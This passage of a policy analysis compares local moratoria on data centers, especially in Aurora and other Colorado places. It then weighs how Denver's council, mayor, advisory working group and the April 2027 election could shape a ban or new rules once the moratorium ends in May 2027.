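### Aurora and the Trident project

Proposals for a moratorium failed at least three times in Aurora, Denver's eastern neighbor, before one passed in November 2026.

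Aurora's city council rejected the first moratorium proposal, from council member Amy Wiles, in August by 6 to 5, with Mayor Mike Coffman breaking the tie. Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban* describes the proposal as a six-month halt. Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora City Council rejects data center moratorium* says it was indefinite and that the council had removed a separate six-month plan from the agenda. Sentinel Colorado's account is probably right, since it explains how the two proposals could be confused. The council instead passed a resolution from Curtis Gardner to write development standards without a pause. Coffman said the resolution's 30-day timeline decided his vote.

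Public anger over Trident, a data center proposed by Vantage Data Centers, then changed Aurora Mayor Coffman's position. By October 5 he was trying to stop the project "regardless of the litigation risk" to the city (Harford, *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project*, 2026). Two weeks later he canceled a special meeting on an indefinite moratorium because the measure was unlikely to get enough votes (Harford, *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes*, 2026).

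On October 22, Harford reported in *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium* (2026) that the developer wanted Aurora to hold off while it looked for another site. The council rejected a moratorium again a few days later. Resident Gary Zimmerman told members, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us" (Harford, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*, 2026). Another attempt failed in early November, but a proposal to ban tax incentives for data centers advanced (Harford, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*, 2026).

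Aurora's moratorium finally passed on November 23 and lasts through September 2027. Coffman said he was "just grateful that the nightmare is over with", Harford reported. By December 1, Vantage had abandoned its site because of concerns about nearby neighborhoods. But Microsoft was going ahead with its own data center in the city, according to Harford's *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (2026).

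Vantage had been looking for another site for at least a month before the moratorium passed, so the moratorium alone cannot explain why it left. Public opposition and the threat of a moratorium probably influenced the decision more. Vantage also has less reason to sue now that it has given up the site, so Aurora may never learn how serious the litigation risk was.

CoreSite would be harder to move than Vantage, which could abandon a proposal. CoreSite owns its land in Denver, has cleaned it up and has nearly finished the first of its three buildings.

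#### Colorado Springs

Colorado Springs has considered projects one at a time. In June it approved Project Taurus, a 50-megawatt AI data center in a former computer chip plant, according to The Denver Gazette's *Data Center moratoriums take hold along Front Range, but not Colorado Springs*. Opponents appealed, and by August the project was awaiting a final city council vote.

Colorado Springs Mayor Yemi Mobolade separately turned away a data center proposed near the city's airport. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *News5 Investigates learns Colorado Springs mayor rejected proposed data center* that the public learned of this only through an open records request. A city can refuse a data center without a ban, but a quiet refusal gives residents and developers no rule to rely on. Johnston could not have counted on this method to block CoreSite's first building, because Denver's zoning code allowed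 the building by right.

### Long pauses and extensions

Lochbuie, a small town northeast of Denver, has the longest moratorium in Colorado, at five years. Mayor Jamie Jeffery said in July that the town wanted to give all its residents time to be heard. No one appears to have sued over the moratorium. A five-year pause differs little from a ban for a company that wants to build now.

Most Colorado pauses are shorter. Berthoud's trustees voted 5 to 2 in September for a one-year pause (Heltzell, 2026, *Berthoud OKs 1-year pause on data-center applications*). Broomfield and Woodland Park chose 18 months, and Monument chose six months. Broomfield's pause covers only data centers of 10 megawatts or more. In Woodland Park, council member Catharine Nakai warned against a definition so broad that it would stop the city, Walmart or Safeway from having a server room.

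Several governments have needed more time than they first allowed. Jefferson County extended its pause until March 2027, and Larimer County moved its deadline from August 2026 to February 2027. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the council unanimously passed a 150-day moratorium on June 8. On October 26 it approved an extension to as late as October 18, 2027, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The halt could last more than 16 months, over three times as long as the council first planned.

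Hillsboro, Oregon, planned from the start to write its rules in two stages. Its first pause ran for 120 days, to November 24, 2026, with a possible six-month extension. The city scheduled rules on data center locations for the summer and fall, and more detailed design standards for the winter and spring. Denver could do the same by passing its most urgent rules before May 2027 and the rest during a short extension.

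### Why the national counts disagree

In August 2026, the National League of Cities, an association of local governments, counted 76 places that had at least attempted a moratorium or a permanent ban. Two months later, the Scripps news group counted nearly 500 that had passed one, ABC 10 News San Diego reported.

The gap is even harder to explain because the league uses a broader definition that includes failed attempts. Its list includes Cheyenne, Wyoming, and Gardner, Kansas, where proposals did not pass. New moratoria between August and October can explain part of the difference, but probably not a more than sixfold increase.

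The league's list was almost certainly incomplete. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) calls it "by no means exhaustive" and cites a Georgia Tech tracker that found almost 40 local governments with moratoria in Georgia alone. Georgia is unlikely to account for more than half of the national total, given how many places in Colorado and elsewhere have acted. The Scripps figure is the better guide to how widely local restrictions have spread, but it doesn't show how many bans exist because it combines them with moratoria.

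The league's tracker listed only three permanent bans in August: Monterey Park, St. Charles in Missouri and Marshall County in Indiana. It also listed at least 28 cities and counties that had passed ordinances on data centers, including zoning changes. Four cities had instead negotiated detailed agreements with developers. St. Louis secured about $15 million in community benefits that way.

### State moratoria

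New York was the only state with a broad data center moratorium as of August, Wilson reports. Thirty-eight states offered tax incentives to attract data centers. About 14 states had considered a halt or ban by June, and six of them had rejected one. Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium, but voters in three communities there passed local ones in November.

Texas counties have little power over land use. Hill County gave up its moratorium after a developer sued.

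Colorado has no statewide moratorium on data centers. Representative Kyle Brown, who sponsored the failed bill to regulate them, told Wilson that he respects local moratoriums but that they "only exist for a finite period of time," and he thinks they show the need for minimum state standards.

### What pauses have turned into

The table lists eight places where a first pause has ended or where officials have extended it.

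| Place | What followed the first pause | Can a developer apply to build a large data center now? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Illinois | Rules on location, noise, water and power | Yes, in some districts |
| Logan County, Colorado | New rules | Yes |
| Hill County, Texas | Repeal and new approval procedures | Yes |
| Minneapolis | Expired before new rules passed | Yes, under the old rules |
| Boulder County | A 50-kilowatt limit | No |
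| Charlotte | Extension to October 2027 | No |
| Jefferson County | Extension to March 2027 | No |
| Larimer County | Extension to February 2027, with draft limits | No |

Aurora, Illinois, is the most complete example of a pause that led to regulation. The city began a 180-day moratorium in September 2025 and used a task force to draft four ordinances, which the council passed in late March 2026. Data centers can now go only in some manufacturing, office, research and light-industrial districts, according to the Daily Herald's *Aurora restricts where new data centers can be built*. The council also regulated how data centers handle biometric data, which is more relevant to the worries about surveillance in Elyria-Swansea than most zoning rules are.

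Of the five pauses that ended, three led to rules or procedures that still allow data centers, one led to a near-ban and one simply expired. None led directly to a complete ban. But five cases cannot rule out a fairly high chance of one. Suppose every pause had the same chance, *p*, of ending in a ban. The chance that five in a row would end some other way is:

(1 − *p*)⁵

If *p* were 45 percent, this record would still occur about 5 percent of the time. It is weak evidence against a high chance of a ban in Denver, and it is not enough to distinguish a 5 percent chance from a 25 percent chance.

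The calculation also assumes that the five places are a random sample, which they are not. They include a rural Colorado county and Hill County, which ended its pause while facing a lawsuit. Most had short pauses because the longer ones have not ended yet, and places that take longer may choose differently. Voters can also impose a ban regardless of what a council does with its moratorium, as they did in six places in 2026.

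Minneapolis is probably the most useful comparison for Denver because it is a large city whose council wrote rules during a temporary moratorium while some members pressed for a ban. Those members had to settle for case-by-case approval of data centers, and the mayor considered even that too strict. The Denver council's unanimous vote in May was only for the pause.

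## Who will decide, and by when

A majority of Denver's 13 council members would have to approve a ban on data centers, unless residents put the question on the ballot. Mayor Johnston can have his planning department propose a ban and can veto one that the council passes, but he cannot impose one alone. The working group that he and the council named in October can only make recommendations.

The council expects to take up new rules in the summer of 2027. The moratorium ends on May 21, before that debate starts. The winners of the April city election take office in July, possibly before the debate ends.

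### How a ban would become law

Council members and city departments can both propose changes to the zoning code, according to the City of Denver. The planning department could write a ban based on the working group's advice, or a council member could request one without waiting for that advice. Council offices usually do the early research and outreach for their own proposals. Council members have used this route before to regulate a single kind of business, with rules for new gas stations that took effect in February 2025.

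The planning board, whose members the mayor appoints, holds the first public hearing and advises the council, which can pass an amendment the board opposes. Denver Community Planning and Development's *Proposed Denver Revised Municipal Code Zoning Text Amendment* (2019) shows the usual sequence. The department posted a draft on January 7 and scheduled the board's hearing for February 6, with 15 days' notice to neighborhood organizations and the council. After the board's hearing, a council committee reviews the proposal, and then the full council holds its own hearing and votes.

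A bill needs seven votes to pass but nine to override a veto, so five members can sustain one, according to the University of Denver's *Denver Municipal Government*. In 2024 the council voted 7 to 6 to stop the city from clearing homeless encampments in freezing weather. Mayor Johnston vetoed the bill, and the override failed on another 7 to 6 vote, 9NEWS reported. In January 2025 he vetoed a bill to expand needle exchanges one day after the council passed it. His predecessor issued only two policy vetoes in 12 years, according to Axios' *Denver mayor shifts city's power dynamic* (2025). Supporters of a ban may therefore need nine votes unless Johnston endorses it.

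Some of the other rules could go outside the zoning code. *Colorado Moratoria* lists the city's building, energy and climate codes among those Denver might amend. A limit on generators or cooling equipment in one of those codes would probably not need a planning board hearing, so the council could pass it separately if members were still arguing about where to allow data centers.

#### A ban by ballot measure

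Denver residents can also propose an ordinance by petition, and Colorado courts allow initiatives on zoning. If voters approved a ban this way, the mayor could not veto it. The council could still change it with a two-thirds vote, as it did in 2018 when it rewrote a green roof requirement that voters had passed the year before. The council could not change a ban this way if it were part of the city charter.

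No one appears to have filed a data center initiative in Denver. The city's closest precedent is a 2024 initiative to ban slaughterhouses, which would have closed a lamb processing plant in Globeville and which about 64 percent of voters rejected. A ban on new data centers would be easier to defend because it would not close a business or lay off its workers, but the 2024 vote still casts doubt on whether Denver would back one by as wide a margin as Monterey Park did.

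### The working group

The mayor and council announced the working group on October 7, describing it as 26 citizens and experts, according to Booth and Lenz (2026), in *Denver names data center advisory group amid moratorium*. That matches the number of seats in the plan that Government Technology reported in May:

| Interest | Planned seats |
|---|---|
| Community members | 7 |
| City departments | 7 |
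| City council | 3 |
| Advocacy groups | 3 |
| Utilities | 2 |
| Labor unions | 2 |
| Data center industry | 1 |
| Subject matter expert | 1 |

The final split may differ a little. Denver7 reported that by August the city was also looking for air quality experts and people from academia and health care. Applications were open from August 21 to September 4, and community members had to live in Denver.

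Under the May plan, community members and advocacy groups hold ten of the 26 seats, as many as the council and city departments combined. The seven department officials are ex officio members, meaning they serve because of their jobs. If they advise without voting, community members and advocates hold a majority of the other 19 seats. If the officials vote, no group has a majority, and a recommendation for a ban would need support from city staff, council members or people whose employers and unions benefit from data centers.

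The city is spending $400,000 from its Climate Protection Fund on the process. Two outside firms, Group 14 Engineering and Civic Consulting Collaborative, run the meetings and public outreach. The city planned small neighborhood gatherings and formal meetings through 2026 and into 2027. The group does not appear to have published any recommendations yet.

The group will assess the effects of data centers and recommend policies that fit the city's existing plans, according to The Gazette. Its subjects include zoning, noise, air pollution, energy use and cooling. It can also consider a ban. Council member Paul Kashmann, one of the moratorium's sponsors, told Mile High CRE that the group would help evaluate "if and how we might welcome new data centers". He also expects the group to help change the city's plans, so the existing plans are unlikely to rule out a ban.

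#### Complaints about the process

Alfonso Espino of the GES Coalition has the most detailed objections. His coalition gave the city a list of candidates for the group, including environmental advocates and academics who know about data centers. In August, he complained to Denver7 that the city kept changing how it would choose members and that the mayor's office and council members would hand-pick even those who applied through the open process. He called the result "a very politicized working group" and feared "a dog and pony show" whose recommendations officials could ignore.

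The city says it held a public call for members. Council member Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez, another sponsor, said this would give residents an equitable chance to take part. An open call widens the pool of applicants, but it doesn't address Espino's point about who makes the final choice. He is also right that the recommendations aren't binding. That is normal for an advisory group, since only the council can pass an ordinance, but the council could promise to vote publicly on each recommendation.

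Espino also called the delay in setting up the group "really shameful". Johnston replied that the work was worth doing properly because "we don't want to rush into a solution that the residents don't want". The city named the members about three weeks before its own deadline, but 139 days of the one-year moratorium had already passed. Boulder County took only a little longer than that to finish its rules.

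Council member Flor Alvidrez's doubts about the administration's task forces also apply to this group. Its paid facilitators and deadline may help, but it can finish its report on time and still fail if the council does not act.

The industry could object that it has only one seat, even though data centers in Denver range from a few rooms of servers to CoreSite's campus. CoreSite has not publicly objected. The Denver Gazette (2026) reported that its spokesperson said in February that the company looked forward to working with the city on updated regulations. Some residents worry that the industry will have too much influence. Action Network's *Ensure the Data Center Moratorium Protects the People*, a letter that the GES Coalition and its partners drafted for supporters to send to the council, warns against "vague recommendations shaped by corporations and lobbyists".

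### Who wants a ban and who wants rules

Stacie Gilmore, who represents northeast Denver, is the only council member known to have called for a ban. "We need to ban them," she said at a town hall in February, according to Westword's *Denver Mayor Wants to Pull the Plug on New Data Centers*. She said data centers are horrible for the environment and turn nearby well water brown. The claim about wells is mostly irrelevant to Denver, where homes get their water from a utility.

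The moratorium's three sponsors have not gone that far. Kashmann is the most open to a ban, since he has asked from the start whether any regulations would make more data centers acceptable. Darrell Watson wants rules on "how, where and when data centers can be built", and Gonzales-Gutierrez told the council in May that the pause would allow "equitable regulations that put our communities first", News From The States reported. Both describe regulation, though they could still vote for a ban.

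Johnston's statements in August also leaned toward rules rather than a ban. He listed a ban among the options that month, but he also told Mile High CRE he was confident the city would reach an agreement that set "the gold standard for how these developments should be regulated".

Amanda Sandoval and Kevin Flynn have criticized how the city handled the CoreSite project but have not said what should happen to future projects. Even if Sandoval, Flynn, Alvidrez and Kashmann all joined Gilmore in voting for a ban, it would have five votes, two short of a majority and four short of overriding a veto.

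In its letter, the GES Coalition asks for less than a citywide ban. It wants the council to prohibit new large data centers in neighborhoods that already carry a heavy pollution burden, including Globeville and Elyria-Swansea. Elsewhere, it wants a special review and public hearing for each project, cleaner backup generators with live public reporting of their use, and no public subsidies. Espino told Denver7 that he would like to see data centers "heavily regulated". A council member could meet most of the coalition's demands without voting for a ban, although that would disappoint some of the residents who spoke in May.

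#### What residents think

There appears to be no published poll of Denver or Colorado residents on a data center ban. The closest is the national Gallup poll that found about 70 percent opposition to local construction. That poll was specifically about AI data centers, according to NPR's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*.

That result probably overstates support for a ban in Denver. Many people picture AI data centers as enormous campuses, and someone can oppose one nearby without wanting to ban them citywide. The people who testified in May are an even poorer guide to public opinion because they chose to come. A representative survey would cost a small part of the working group's $400,000 budget and would show whether residents want data centers at all, as Johnston has asked.

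### The gap after May 21

The main dates come from Axios and from SpectrumVote's *Denver election 2027*, an online election guide:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 16, 2026, to January 21, 2027 | Candidates file for city offices |
| April 6, 2027 | City election |
| By May | Working group makes its recommendations |
| May 21 | Moratorium ends |
| June 1 | Runoff election, if needed |
| July | New terms begin for the mayor and council |
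| Summer | Council takes up a package of data center policies |

Denver cannot follow this schedule without leaving a gap between the moratorium and the new rules. A recent zoning amendment gives an idea of how long the gap could be. The planning board held its hearing on changes to the city's rezoning process on December 4, 2024, according to Otten Johnson's *Denver Adopts Modifications to Rezoning Approval Criteria and Public Notification Requirements*. The council approved them on February 3, as City and County of Denver's *City Council approves improvements to Denver's rezoning process* (2025) records, and they took effect on February 25. Adding the 30 days between the draft and the planning board hearing in the 2019 case gives:

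30 days to the board hearing + 61 days to the council vote + 22 days to taking effect = 113 days

If the working group reported on May 1 and planners published a finished ordinance the same day, the rules would take effect around August 22, three months after the moratorium ends. To avoid a gap at that pace, planners would have to publish their draft by January 28, months before the group is due to finish. The August date is optimistic because it allows no time for drafting. The rezoning changes followed more than two years of public engagement.

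During a gap, developers could apply under the old rules. CoreSite, which already owns a site, would have the most to gain. It could apply early to strengthen its claim to those rules, even if it did not plan to build for several years.

#### Extending the moratorium

On the present schedule, Denver will almost certainly need to extend the moratorium. The mayor's office and the three council sponsors have agreed to support an extension if necessary, but it would require an ordinance, and the sponsors would need at least four more votes to pass it. They can probably get them, since the whole council supported the original moratorium.

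The first moratorium took effect 51 days after a council committee approved it. If an extension took as long, the committee would need to approve it by March 31, six days before the election and probably before the working group had finished. The council could move faster, but it should not wait for the group's recommendations before starting.

An extension through December 2027 would fit Johnston's estimate that rules could be in place before 2028. The moratorium would then last a little over 19 months in total. The legal risk would grow after the first year, so the council would be wise to set a firm end date and record what work remains.

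### The April election

The mayor's office and all 13 council seats are on the ballot on April 6. Any race in which no candidate wins a majority goes to a runoff on June 1. The current council will still be in office when the moratorium ends, so it will decide on the extension. A vote on permanent rules later in the summer could fall to the new council.

The turnover could remove a ban's clearest supporter from the council. Denver limits council members to three consecutive terms, and SpectrumVote lists Gilmore and Flynn as unable to run again. Kashmann, first elected in 2015, is also finishing his third term, so he should be leaving too, although SpectrumVote does not list him as term-limited. If the council votes after the new terms begin in July, neither Gilmore nor the moratorium's most skeptical sponsor will take part.

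Melissa Mejía, a housing advocate and democratic socialist, has already taken over one citywide council seat, which she won in November with 69,181 votes, according to The Denver Focal's *Melissa Mejía Wins Denver City Council At-Large Seat, Pledges Working-Class Agenda* (2026). Her stated priorities are tenants' rights, worker protections and preventing displacement. She does not appear to have taken a position on a data center ban. She has registered to run again in 2027.

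SpectrumVote listed ten people, including Johnston, with active campaign committees for mayor, though none can formally file until December 16. They include Lisa Calderón, who lost to Johnston in 2023, and council member Shontel Lewis, who registered in July (Denver7, *Shontel Lewis running for Denver mayor in 2027 election*). Lewis is campaigning on affordability, housing, city services and taxing the rich, according to The Denver Focal's *Shontel Lewis, Democratic Socialist, Launches Bid for Denver Mayor* (2026). None of Johnston's challengers appears to have made data centers a major issue.

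That could change if the race is close. *Denver Mayor Mike Johnston needs to find some campaign urgency* (Nicolais, 2026) argues that the political climate is far worse for the mayor than when he won in 2023. If Nicolais is right, Johnston has little reason to rule out a ban before April, and even less to let the moratorium lapse on May 21, eleven days before a possible runoff. If Johnston loses, his successor will gain the veto in July, and a ban would then need seven votes instead of nine if the new mayor supported it.
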